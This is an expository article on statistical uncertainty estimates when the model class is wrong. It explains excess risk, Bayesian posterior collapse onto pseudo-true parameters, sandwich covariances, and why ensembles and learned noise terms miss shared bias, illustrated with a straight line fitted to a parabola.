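# Uncertainty estimates when the model class is wrong, and auxiliary models that predict a model's errors

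## The parts of a prediction error

An uncertainty estimate is a number that indicates how far wrong a prediction may be. People use these estimates to decide which cases a program should pass to a human, which experiment to run next, or how much to stake on a forecast. Most methods take many candidate models that fit the training data, compute each one's prediction for a new input, and report the spread of the predictions. The candidates all come from one family, such as straight lines, or neural networks of one shape trained in one way. When no model in the family is right, the candidates can agree closely and share the same mistake, so the spread can be small where the error is large.

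Another approach is to train a second model on errors that the first model has already made. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) presents a general version, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction. Judging either approach requires separating a prediction error into the part that more data can reduce, the part that only a better model can reduce, and the part that nothing can reduce.

### Loss, risk and the best possible predictor

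A predictor f takes an input x and returns f(x), a guess about an outcome y. A loss function assigns a penalty to each pair of outcome and guess. For numerical outcomes, the usual choice is squared loss, (y − f(x))². For categorical outcomes, f usually returns a probability for each category, and log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability f assigned to the category that occurred. With natural logarithms, the log loss is 0.105 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.303 if it was 0.1.

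A single loss is partly luck. Averaging over all the outcomes that can follow from the same x removes the luck and leaves the point-wise risk:

R(f, x) = E[ loss(Y, f(x)) | X = x ]

Averaging this again over the inputs gives the overall risk R(f), the number people normally use to rank predictors. The risk at a single input can differ a great deal from R(f). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable a test result is for her and has little use for the test's average reliability.

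The Bayes predictor, f\*, is the predictor with the lowest possible point-wise risk at every x, whatever sort of function that takes. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with Bayesian inference.) Its own risk is rarely zero, because the same x can lead to different outcomes. That remainder, A(x) = R(f\*, x), is the aleatoric uncertainty at x, from the Latin word for dice. Whatever risk a predictor carries beyond it is the excess risk:

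ER(f, x) = R(f, x) − A(x)

Lahlou and colleagues use the excess risk to measure epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, someone asked whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail may be as unsure as someone asked about the next coin toss, but only the first person could remove the uncertainty by checking a dictionary. They also caution that whether uncertainty is "irreducible" depends on which features are recorded, since two classes that overlap on one feature may separate cleanly when a second is added. A(x) is therefore a floor for a given set of inputs, and measuring something new about each case can lower it.

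For squared loss the excess risk has a simple form. Suppose the outcomes at x scatter around a true mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The Bayes predictor is then μ itself, and because the scatter averages to zero,

R(f, x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

The first term is A(x). The second, the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean, is the excess risk.

For log loss, write p for the true probabilities at x and q for the predicted ones. A(x) is now the entropy of p, a standard measure of how unpredictable a draw from p is, and the excess risk is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q:

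D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. It is zero when q matches p and positive otherwise. If a forecast gives a fair coin a 0.9 probability of heads, the expected log loss is 1.204. Of this, 0.693 is the coin's entropy, which even a perfect forecaster would incur, and the remaining 0.511 is the divergence.

### When the right answer is outside the class

A learning method can return only some functions, and these make up its hypothesis class. Lahlou and colleagues point out that this set depends on the architecture, the optimiser's settings, the rule for when to stop training and, in a Bayesian method, the prior. A method is misspecified when the Bayes predictor lies outside its hypothesis class.

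Kato, Tax and Loog (2023), in *A View on Model Misspecification in Uncertainty Quantification*, hold that misspecification is normal for any model, since models simplify. In one of their examples, only the noise assumption is wrong. The true noise has heavy tails but the model assumes a Gaussian, so no amount of data will make the model match the true distribution. In another, a car reaches a fork in the road where drivers go left or right, and a model with a single Gaussian output predicts the average of the two, which sends the car toward the middle.

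In the fork example, the loss also determines how much of the error counts as excess risk. Under squared loss, the middle is the Bayes predictor, so its excess risk is zero and all of the danger counts as aleatoric. Under log loss, the right answer is a distribution with two peaks, which a single Gaussian cannot represent, so the same model is misspecified. If the loss is badly chosen, even an exact estimate of excess risk can miss a serious error.

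### A straight line through a parabola

For example, suppose x is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and y is x² plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. Under squared loss, the Bayes predictor is the parabola x², and A(x) is 0.01 everywhere. But the hypothesis class contains only straight lines, a + bx.

The best line minimises the average of (x² − a − bx)². Its slope is zero because the inputs are symmetric around zero, so any tilt that brings the line closer to the parabola on one side takes it further away on the other. Its height is the average of x², which is 1/3, so its squared bias at x is (x² − 1/3)².

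| x | True mean | Best line | Squared bias | Noise | Point-wise risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.01 | 0.121 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.017 |
| 0.577 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.01 | 0.454 |
| Average over all x | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.089 | 0.01 | 0.099 |

The average squared bias is 4/45, about nine-tenths of the best line's total risk. At x = 1 the line misses the true mean by 0.67, nearly seven standard deviations of the noise, while at x = 0.577, where the line and parabola cross, it matches the true mean. The line is best only on average. Many other lines are closer to the true mean at x = 1, but all of them do worse elsewhere.

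### Splitting the excess risk

In practice nobody has the best line either, only a line fitted to a finite sample. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) give the classical division of the excess risk, which is the fitted predictor's risk minus that of the Bayes predictor. The approximation error is the difference in risk between the best member of the class and the Bayes predictor, and the estimation error is the difference between the fitted predictor and that best member. Enlarging the class tends to reduce the approximation error and increase the estimation error, because a larger class offers more ways to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

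*Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) shows that the two gaps need not equal bias and variance, though many texts equate them. If we run the same method on many training sets of the same size, the resulting predictors scatter around their average, and this scatter is the variance. The average predictor can itself differ from the best member of the class, and the difference between their risks is the estimation bias. Ridge regression, for example, penalises large coefficients, so its fits are systematically too flat, and averaging many of them does not correct this.

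Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, divide the variance once more. Some of it comes from the finite sample. The rest comes from the training procedure, above all from the random seeds that set a network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the data. The full account, averaged over inputs, training sets and seeds, reads:

expected excess risk = approximation error + estimation bias + variance from finite data + variance from random seeds

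Each part has its own remedy. A larger sample lowers the variance from finite data, and averaging several training runs lowers the variance from seeds. Estimation bias gives way to weaker regularisation or to a sample large enough to make the regularisation unimportant. Approximation error responds only to a change of class. (Jiménez and colleagues also list a fifth source, a difference between the training data and the data a model later meets.)

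In the straight-line example, three of the four parts are negligible or soon become so as the sample grows. Least squares has an exact solution, so random seeds add no variance. Brown and Ali put its estimation bias at zero. A small bias remains when the truth is curved and the inputs are drawn at random, but with 100 points it shifts the average line by less than 0.003. The variance from finite data, averaged over x, is roughly 0.25/n for a sample of n points, which is 0.0025 with 100 points and 0.000025 with 10,000. The approximation error is 0.089 at any sample size, but adding an x² term to the model would remove it.

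How one defines the model class affects whether an error counts as approximation error or estimation bias, but not how large it is. For example, a neural network might be able to represent the parabola, but its training might always stop at something smoother. Jiménez and colleagues would count the shortfall as estimation bias because they define the class by the parameters a network can take, while Lahlou and colleagues include the training procedure in the class and would call the network misspecified.

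Estimation bias can also be negative. Brown and Ali give the example of regression stumps, which are predictors with a single step. The average of two stumps has two steps, so it lies outside the class and can predict better than any stump. In their experiment with regression trees on synthetic data, the total bias fell to zero once the trees were more than about six levels deep, because a negative estimation bias cancelled the approximation error, which was still positive. So a total bias of zero does not prove that the class contains the right answer.

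### What authors mean by "model uncertainty"

The literature has no settled names for these parts, and "model uncertainty" is the name most likely to mislead. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use it for the gap between the best member of the class and the Bayes predictor. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, use it for uncertainty about a network's parameters, which can be "explained away given enough data". For the straight line with unlimited data, the parameter uncertainty is zero but the gap is still 0.089. A reader who mistakes low parameter uncertainty for a small gap will wrongly conclude that someone has checked the model class.

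The term "approximation" is almost as confusing. In learning theory, approximation error is the error due to the model class, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman use "approximation uncertainty" for the error due to finite data. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), on prediction in medicine, gives "approximation uncertainty" as another name for estimation uncertainty, and extends model uncertainty to include the choice of input variables and tuning methods.

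| Source | Error of the class | Error from finite data |
|---|---|---|
| Von Luxburg and Schölkopf | approximation error | estimation error |
| Hüllermeier and Waegeman | model uncertainty | approximation uncertainty |
| Kendall and Gal | no separate term | model uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty |
| Jiménez and colleagues | approximation error, which with estimation bias makes up model uncertainty | data uncertainty, a part of estimation uncertainty |

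Other fields have been more careful. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, notes that "epistemic" in machine learning usually refers only to uncertainty about the parameters, whereas specialists in computer simulation separate parameter uncertainty from structural uncertainty, which comes from the model itself being wrong.

Researchers disagree even about where to draw the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss a linear model of quadratic data much like the example above and describe two schools. One defines aleatoric uncertainty as whatever the best model *in the chosen class* cannot remove, which includes the error of the class itself. The other, which includes Lahlou and colleagues, counts only the noise in the outcomes. At x = 1 the first school would report an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.454 and the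 second 0.01. The second convention is more useful here, because a practitioner who treats the 0.444 difference as irreducible has no reason to look for a better class.

### The view from inside

Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that standard treatments ignore the error due to the model class. Capturing it would require weighing whole model classes against one another, which they consider impractical. For very flexible learners such as deep networks, they think one can safely assume this error is close to zero. Jiménez and colleagues accept much of this but argue that estimation bias remains in flexible networks, because training on finite data requires some regularisation.

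Restricting the class can also make the uncertainty estimate more confident, even though a narrower class has a greater risk of excluding the truth. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) reproduces a picture of this, in which a query point has no training data nearby and two groups of labelled points lie some way off. If the class contains only straight boundaries, the query point falls on the positive side with high certainty. If the class also contains curved boundaries, some of those that fit the same data put the point on the positive side and others put it on the negative side, so the certainty disappears.

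## How a Bayesian posterior becomes sure of a wrong model

Bayesian inference measures disagreement inside one class, and its mathematics is simple enough to show how that disagreement can vanish while the error stays. Each member of the hypothesis class has a parameter θ, which for a straight line is the pair of intercept and slope. An analyst starts from a prior π(θ), a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each parameter is before any data arrive. The likelihood p(y | θ) is the probability of the observed data under the model with parameter θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the total, so that the result sums to one:

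π(θ | y) = π(θ) p(y | θ) / ∫ π(t) p(y | t) dt

This new distribution is the posterior. To predict at a new input, the analyst averages the predictions from all parameter values, weighting each by its posterior probability. The spread of those predictions is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

The prior and the likelihood can both be wrong. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the influence of the prior fades as the sample grows, while the effect of a wrong likelihood generally does not.

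### Why the spread shrinks anyway

Take two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and n independent observations. Dividing one posterior probability by the other cancels the denominator and leaves

log [ π(θ₁ | y) / π(θ₂ | y) ] = log [ π(θ₁) / π(θ₂) ] + Σ log [ p(yᵢ | θ₁) / p(yᵢ | θ₂) ]

The prior term is fixed, and the sum gains one term with every observation. By the law of large numbers, the average term in the sum approaches D(P₀ ‖ θ₂) − D(P₀ ‖ θ₁), where P₀ is the true distribution of the data and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The log odds in favour of the closer model therefore grow in proportion to n, at a rate that depends only on this difference, however far both models are from the truth. The denominator of Bayes' rule reflects how well the whole class fits, and an analyst can use it to compare classes, but it is the same for every θ, so it cannot widen the posterior.

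Suppose a coin is fair, but the class contains only two models of it, one with a 0.7 chance of heads and one with 0.2. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, an analyst who began with even odds favours the 0.7 model by about 800,000 to 1. These tosses are about 6,000 times as probable under a fair-coin model as under the 0.7 model, but the class has no fair-coin model. The posterior is calculated correctly, but it gives the probability of each model on the assumption that one of the two is right.

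Jewson describes another way to see the collapse. The posterior is also the distribution q over parameters that minimises the sum of two terms:

E_q[ −log p(y | θ) ] + D(q ‖ π)

The first term is the log loss summed over the data and averaged over parameters drawn from q, and the second penalises q's distance from the prior. The first term grows with n, so the second eventually matters very little, and the best q puts nearly all its mass on the parameter with the lowest loss. Neither term measures the gap between the predictions' spread and their actual errors.

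Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions, as the sample grows, the posterior becomes confined to a set of parameters that depends on the model, the prior's support and the true distribution. Usually this set has one member, the pseudo-true parameter θ\*, whose distribution has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for model classes with infinitely many parameters, if the class is not too large and the prior puts enough mass near the best members.

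Berk's set can also contain several points, and he gave an example in which the posterior never settles on one of them. In the coin example, replacing the 0.2 model with a 0.3 model makes both candidates equally far from the truth. The log odds are then 0.85 times the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. After 10,000 fair tosses, that difference is typically around 100 in either direction, so the log odds are about 85 in favor of one model or the other. At most points in the sequence, the analyst is almost certain of one of two equally bad models, and which one depends on luck and will eventually change.

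Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, calls a posterior consistent if it converges to the true distribution and says it concentrates if it converges to the best model in the class. The posterior of a misspecified model may only concentrate. Seizilles and Siebel (2026), in *Posterior Contraction under Misspecification and Heteroscedasticity in Non-Linear Inverse Problems*, studied models that use approximate noise levels or an approximate solution to a physical equation, such as the equations of fluid flow. If the approximation improves fast enough as the sample grows, the posterior still converges to the true parameter, at the same rate as in a correct model. This could apply to an engineer who refines a numerical solver, but not to someone fitting a line to a parabola, because the gap between the line and the parabola doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

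### The posterior for a straight line

In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a parabola, suppose the analyst knows that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and uses a flat prior over intercept and slope. With Gaussian noise of known size, the divergence of a line from the truth is the average squared distance between them divided by twice the noise variance. The pseudo-true parameter therefore gives the line with the smallest average squared distance from the parabola, which is flat at a height of 1/3.

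The posterior for this model is Gaussian. Its centre is the least-squares line and its covariance is σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where σ² is the noise variance and X is a table with a column of ones and a column of inputs. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, XᵀX is close to a diagonal matrix with entries n and n/3. The posterior variance of the line's height at x is then approximately

0.01 (1 + 3x²) / n

The outcomes y do not appear in this formula, so the width depends only on the assumed noise, the number of inputs and their positions. Data from a straight line and data from a parabola give posteriors of exactly the same width if the inputs are the same.

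| Sample size | Posterior standard deviation at x = 1 | Error of the best line at x = 1 | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.667 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 0.0063 | 0.667 | 105 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.667 | 333 |

The posterior standard deviation does not even reliably indicate which inputs have larger errors. With 100 points, it is 0.010 at x = 0, where the line misses the true mean by 0.333, and 0.014 at x = 0.577, where the line matches the true mean.

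Adding the known noise to the prediction does not help much. With 100 points, the 95% interval for a new outcome at x = 1 runs from about 0.13 to 0.53, while the actual outcomes scatter around 1. (A model that also learned a noise level would give a wider interval, but nearly the same width at every x.)

The misfit is still easy to find. The squared residuals average nearly 0.1, about ten times the value assumed in the model, and a plot of them against x would show the curve at once. But Bayes' rule does not include this check, so the analyst has to think of making it.

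White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, show a similar effect with a sine curve. The data follow sin(x) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4, and the model is a straight line with the correct noise level. They plotted the 95% credible interval for the line, the range that holds 95% of the posterior probability at each x, using 15, 50 and 250 observations. The interval narrowed around the wrong line as the sample grew. With a weak prior, its width should fall by a factor of about four between 15 and 250 observations.

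Their plot compares this interval with the 95% range of the data, which includes the noise. Part of the difference would therefore appear even with a correct model, because an interval for the mean should become narrower than the scatter of the data. But this one narrows around a line when the true mean is a sine curve. White and colleagues mention two warning signs that practitioners can check for without knowing the true mean: intervals that contain too few of the observations, and residuals that lean to one side.

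### What the theorem says about width

A confidence set is computed from data by a procedure whose sets contain the target at a stated rate across repeated samples. A credible set contains a stated share of the probability in a single posterior. By the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, if a smooth model is correct and there is enough data, the posterior is close to a Gaussian centered on the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value under which the data are most probable. A 95% credible set is then also approximately a 95% confidence set. This theorem is much of the reason for trusting Bayesian intervals.

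Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved what remains of it when the model is wrong. Write θ̂ for the maximum likelihood estimate. For large n,

posterior ≈ N( θ̂, V⁻¹ / n )

where N(m, C) is a Gaussian with mean m and covariance C. The matrix V contains the second derivatives of the Kullback-Leibler divergence at θ\*, so it measures how quickly the fit worsens as θ moves away from the best value. The sign ≈ means that the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set goes to zero. The theorem requires a unique best parameter, a prior with positive density around it, and a posterior that shrinks towards it at the usual rate of 1/√n. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, replaced the usual technical smoothness conditions with convexity, for models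 whose log-likelihood and log-prior are concave.

If an analyst could collect many samples of size n and compute θ̂ from each, the estimates would scatter around θ\* with a different covariance:

θ̂ ≈ N( θ\*, V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n )

J is the covariance, under the true distribution, of the gradient of one observation's log-likelihood at θ\*. Statisticians call V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. If the model is correct, J equals V and the sandwich covariance reduces to V⁻¹. The two covariances generally differ when the model is wrong, so the posterior has the right centre for estimating θ\* but usually the wrong width.

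Misspecification can make a credible interval for θ\* too narrow or too wide. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that assumes a standard deviation of 1 and estimates only the mean. Its 95% credible interval contains the true mean in 67% of samples if the true standard deviation is 2, in about 16% if it is 10, and in more than 99.9% if it is 0.5. Coverage approaches 0 as the true standard deviation grows and 1 as it shrinks.

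The sandwich formula estimates the variance of the fitted straight line's height at x as about (0.099 + 0.449x²)/n. With 100 points, the standard deviation at x = 1 is 0.074, nearly four times the posterior's 0.020. A 95% credible interval at x = 1 therefore contains the height of the best line in only about 40% of samples.

Most of the extra scatter comes from curvature in the true relationship, not from noise. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that when the true relationship is curved and the inputs are random, the fitted slope varies from sample to sample even if the outcomes contain no noise, because each sample covers the curve differently. At x = 1, noise contributes 0.04 to the numerator of the variance and curvature contributes 0.508.

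### A correct interval for the wrong target

The sandwich correction fixes only the spread around the pseudo-true parameter. At x = 1 the best line is still 0.667 away from the true mean, or 9 corrected standard deviations with 100 points and 90 with 10,000. The corrected interval estimates where the best line lies, not what the outcome at x = 1 will be.

Buja and colleagues stress that in a misspecified regression, the slope of the best line also depends on the distribution of the inputs. If the inputs had been uniform between 0 and 1, the best line through the same parabola would have been x − 1/6. Its slope would have been 1 instead of 0, and its error at x = 1 would have been 0.167 instead of 0.667, even though the relation between x and y is the same.

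*On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012) argues that the sandwich estimator adds little when a model is nearly correct, because the ordinary standard errors are nearly correct too. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich may fix the variance, but the parameters themselves are "likely to be meaningless" except as descriptions of the data. This is somewhat too harsh for prediction, since the best line still has the lowest average squared error of any line. The objection has much more force for someone who wants a parameter with a causal meaning, or a reliable prediction at one particular x.

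In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) ask when a Bayesian who admits that the model may be wrong should still end up at the pseudo-true value. They consider linear models in economics and remove sampling error by assuming that the researcher observes the exact distribution of the data. Their priors cover both the quantity of interest and the amount of misspecification. Within the family of priors they study, the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value only if the prior treats misspecification as negligible and the researcher still believes it is as small as possible after the data have shown the model to be badly wrong. Small changes to the prior prevent this concentration. Researchers with different views about the misspecification then reach different posteriors, even though they know the data distribution exactly.

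With unlimited data the standard posterior has no width, and Andrews and colleagues show that in their setting this certainty comes from an assumption about misspecification that few economists would defend. One obvious correction is to set an upper limit on how wrong the model may be and keep every parameter value within that limit. They find that this range can become narrower as the data contradict the model more strongly, because even the best value then comes close to the limit and fewer values qualify. They instead propose intervals that widen as the misfit grows.

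### When the posterior misses the best model as well

In the cases so far, the posterior has at least concentrated on the best model in the class. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, constructed a regression problem in which it does not do so at any ordinary sample size.

In the simplest version, a fair coin decides the type of each data point. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1 and y is noise with mean zero. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The model class consists of polynomials up to degree 50, each with Gaussian noise of the same size at every x. The true mean is zero everywhere, which the simplest model in the class represents exactly. Only the noise assumption is wrong, because half the points have no noise. The class contains the Bayes predictor under squared loss, so the mean prediction is not misspecified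 by the definition that Lahlou and colleagues use.

With 100 observations, the posterior mean is a wiggly curve that overfits the data. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0, 0), the same method did very well, even though those points lie exactly on the true curve and would be expected to help.

Grünwald and van Ommen's longer version of the paper (2014) gives the full design of the main experiments. The inputs are up to 50 or up to 100 independent Gaussian variables. Only the first four affect the outcome, each with a coefficient of 0.1. In the correct-model condition, the noise variance is 1/40. In the wrong-model condition, half the points are zero in every coordinate and the rest have a noise variance of 1/20, so the average is still 1/40. The prior favours models with few inputs, though a uniform prior gave indistinguishable results. The reported curves average 30 runs.

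Standard Bayesian inference performed excellently when the model was correct, and raising the maximum number of inputs from 50 to 100 made essentially no difference. When the model was wrong, it did badly on all three measures: squared error, choice of the right number of inputs, and the ratio of its actual squared error to the squared error the posterior implied. Half of the points carry almost no information, so a sound method should need about twice as much data to reach a given accuracy, but standard Bayes needed far more. It eventually recovered, though later with 100 possible inputs than with 50.

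The posterior weight of a polynomial degree depends on how well the Bayesian predictions from that degree have scored under log loss so far, and those predictions are mixtures over many curves. High-degree curves can all pass near zero at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere, so their mixture is narrow at x = 0 and wide at other inputs. This resembles the real noise pattern more closely than any single model in the class can, so the mixture scores better under log loss, even though its individual curves are poor and their average predicts the mean badly. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. Bochkina connects it with the shape of the model class, because when a mixture of two members is not itself a member, the posterior may approach the best mixture and never settle on the best single model.

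Grünwald and van Ommen show the failure in simulations with finite classes and do not prove that it persists forever, although Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved a similar failure in a more artificial classification problem. They call their own wrong-model experiment "evilly chosen", but a smaller effect remains when the easy points lie elsewhere and have a little noise. They also cite work on several real data sets in which a modified posterior that gives the likelihood less weight clearly outperformed the standard one. The known theorems that guarantee concentration in wrong models need stronger conditions than those for correct models, and they show that one of the weakest sets of conditions does not hold in their example. The posterior is therefore guaranteed to find the best model in the class only under certain conditions, and a wrong noise assumption can be enough to make it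 fail.

### Adding data to a badly fitted region

Flexible models, like the straight line, can have a posterior variance that doesn't depend on the outcomes. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions, in which a kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. Once the analyst has fixed the kernel and the noise level, the posterior variance at x depends only on the positions of the inputs.

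Lahlou and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a function of one variable. They fitted a Gaussian process to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2, with none in the gap. The model's standard deviation increased in the gap, but the true function still ran well outside the uncertainty band. When they added five points and fitted the process again, the standard deviation fell to almost zero everywhere.

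An analyst could judge the first model's reliability by comparing its errors at the new points with the standard deviations it had given. Refitting uses the outcomes to move the curve but keeps no record of that comparison. A program that explores uncertain regions would now skip the interval between 0.5 and 1.5, even though the model had just been badly overconfident there. This is one toy example, and a kernel that allowed faster variation would have given a wider band in the gap. But an analyst has to choose the kernel before seeing the function, and the posterior variance does not show that the choice was poor.

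The problem matters most when the uncertainty estimate determines which data to collect. Lahlou and colleagues cite Box and Draper, who argued in 1959 that in experimental design the error from a wrong model can matter at least as much as the variance.

The straight line gives an extreme case. The posterior variance of a fitted line is always largest at one end of the range, so a program that measures where the variance is largest will alternate between x = −1 and x = 1. The true mean is 1 at both ends, so the fitted line is flat at a height of about 1. After 100 such measurements, the posterior standard deviation is smallest at x = 0, where it is 0.01, but the error there is the largest, at 1.0. The residuals would not reveal the problem either, because the line fits the data at the only two inputs the program measured.

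## How ensembles and learned noise terms miss shared errors

A neural network has too many weights for anyone to compute its posterior exactly, so practitioners obtain a handful of predictors and use the spread of their predictions in place of the posterior's. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, describe two popular ways to do this. A deep ensemble is several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, and leaving it on at prediction time gives a different answer on every pass. The bootstrap, an older method from statistics, trains each predictor on a random resample of the training set, drawn with replacement.

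Suppose there are M predictors, and predictor m outputs a mean fₘ(x) and a noise variance sₘ(x). Write f̄(x) for the average of the means. If we pick a predictor at random and draw an outcome from it, the variance of that outcome is

(1/M) Σ sₘ(x) + (1/M) Σ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))²

The first term, the average predicted variance, serves as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, the variance of the predicted means, measures disagreement and serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For categorical outcomes, the usual measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

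### Why a shared error cancels

Let b(x) be the average error of the predictors at x, and let dₘ(x) be whatever else is wrong with predictor m. Then

fₘ(x) = μ(x) + b(x) + dₘ(x)

where μ(x) is the true mean and the dₘ(x) add up to zero. The average prediction is μ(x) + b(x). Subtracting it from fₘ(x) leaves only dₘ(x), so the disagreement is the average of dₘ(x)², and b(x) has dropped out. If three networks predict 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, their disagreement is 0.007 whether the true mean is 5 or 7. The same thing happens with categories. If every member gives a probability of 0.9 to the same wrong answer out of two, both entropies are 0.325 and the disagreement is zero.

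Under squared loss, the members' average excess risk is b(x)² plus their disagreement. But people normally use the ensemble's average prediction, whose excess risk is just b(x)². The disagreement therefore equals the error that averaging removes, and doesn't include the b(x)² that remains.

The shared error b(x) includes the effects of everything the members have in common. Members of a deep ensemble share the architecture, the regularisation and the training sample, so an unrepresentative sample skews all their predictions in the same way. Bootstrap members are trained on different resamples, so their disagreement should reflect some of the sampling error, but they still share the model class.

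Disagreement can still reveal missing data, because members that agree near the training data often extrapolate in different directions. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates the desired behavior with a model that learned a sine wave between −π and π. Its uncertainty grows outside that range, where its predictions go wrong. The algebra also allows b(x) and the disagreement to rise and fall together across inputs, but whether they do is an empirical question.

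### Where the shared error goes

Many regression networks learn their own noise level. They have one output for the mean, f(x), and another for the noise variance, s(x), and training minimises the Gaussian log loss, which apart from a constant is

(y − f(x))² / (2 s(x)) + ½ log s(x)

To see what s(x) converges to, average over the outcomes at a single x. The average of (y − f(x))² is the point-wise risk under squared loss, σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))², so the expected loss is

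[ σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))² ] / (2 s(x)) + ½ log s(x)

Setting the derivative with respect to s(x) to zero gives

s(x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

The learned noise variance is the true noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean, a result Jiménez and colleagues give in an appendix. (A formula in their main text counts the noise twice by adding σ² to the average of (y − f(x))², which already includes it.) The derivation assumes enough data and a noise output flexible enough to take the best value at each x. If a network memorises its training outcomes, its residuals on them are tiny and its noise estimate can be too low.

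A straight line fitted to a parabola, with one noise level for all inputs, shows both effects. The best-fitting noise variance is the average squared residual, 0.0989, which is the true noise variance of 0.01 plus 0.0889 from the line's misfit. The lines in a deep ensemble are identical, because random seeds do not affect the least-squares solution. Lines fitted to bootstrap resamples do vary, by about as much as the sandwich formula predicts.

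| x | Squared error of the best line | True noise | Learned noise | Disagreement, deep ensemble | Disagreement, bootstrap with 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.01 | 0.0989 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.577 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0989 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.01 | 0.0989 | 0 | 0.0055 |

The bootstrap disagreement is correctly largest at x = 1, but it is about 80 times too small there. It is also larger at x = 0.577, where the line is exactly right, than at x = 0, where the line misses by a third. The learned noise is about ten times the true noise at every input. It matches the expected squared error only on average, and is far too low at x = 1 and far too high at x = 0.577.

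If the noise variance can depend on x but the mean must stay a straight line, the noise estimate matches the point-wise risk at every input, but the mean gets worse. The loss divides each squared error by the noise estimate s(x), so inputs with a high estimate count for less, and the fit can get even worse where it was already bad. With plenty of data, the best line drops from a height of 0.333 to about 0.152. Its average squared error rises from 0.089 to 0.122, and its error at x = 1 grows from 0.667 to 0.848. The learned noise variance there is 0.73, more than 70 times the true value.

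The estimate of 0.73 is the correct expected squared error at x = 1, which may be enough for someone who only wants to know the size of the error. But anyone who reads it as noise will wrongly treat nearly all of it as irreducible. Jiménez and colleagues discuss several changes to training that improve the fit of the mean, such as a warm-up period before the network learns its noise level. These changes can reduce the bias, but any remaining bias still ends up in the noise estimate.

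### Measuring what the methods leave out

With real data nobody knows the true mean, so Jiménez and colleagues began with a synthetic task. The outcome is sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) plus Gaussian noise with variance x⁴, for x between 0 and 1. Below 0.4, the curve completes more than seven full oscillations and the data have very little noise. Above 0.4, where most of the training points lie, the curve is smooth but the data are noisy. They trained deep ensembles of 10 networks, each with four hidden layers of 100 units, on 50, 100 or 500 points.

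The networks missed the oscillations in the left-hand region. The ensemble's noise estimate was high there, although the true noise was close to zero, and its members disagreed little. More data reduced their disagreement further, even where the prediction was still clearly wrong.

To find out how much variance there was to detect, they built a "reference distribution" by drawing 20 new datasets from the known process and training 10 networks with different random seeds on each. The variance of the 200 predictions at a given x is the sum of the variance between seeds, averaged over the datasets, and the variance between datasets, after averaging over the seeds. A deep ensemble is trained on only one dataset, so it can estimate only the first part.

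With 100 training points, the average variance in the reference distribution was 0.041, and the deep ensemble's disagreement was 0.007. The ensemble's predictions differed from the true mean by 0.147 on average, so the average squared bias was at least 0.022, three times the disagreement. With 500 points, the reference variance fell to 0.013, the disagreement to 0.004 and the average difference to 0.100.

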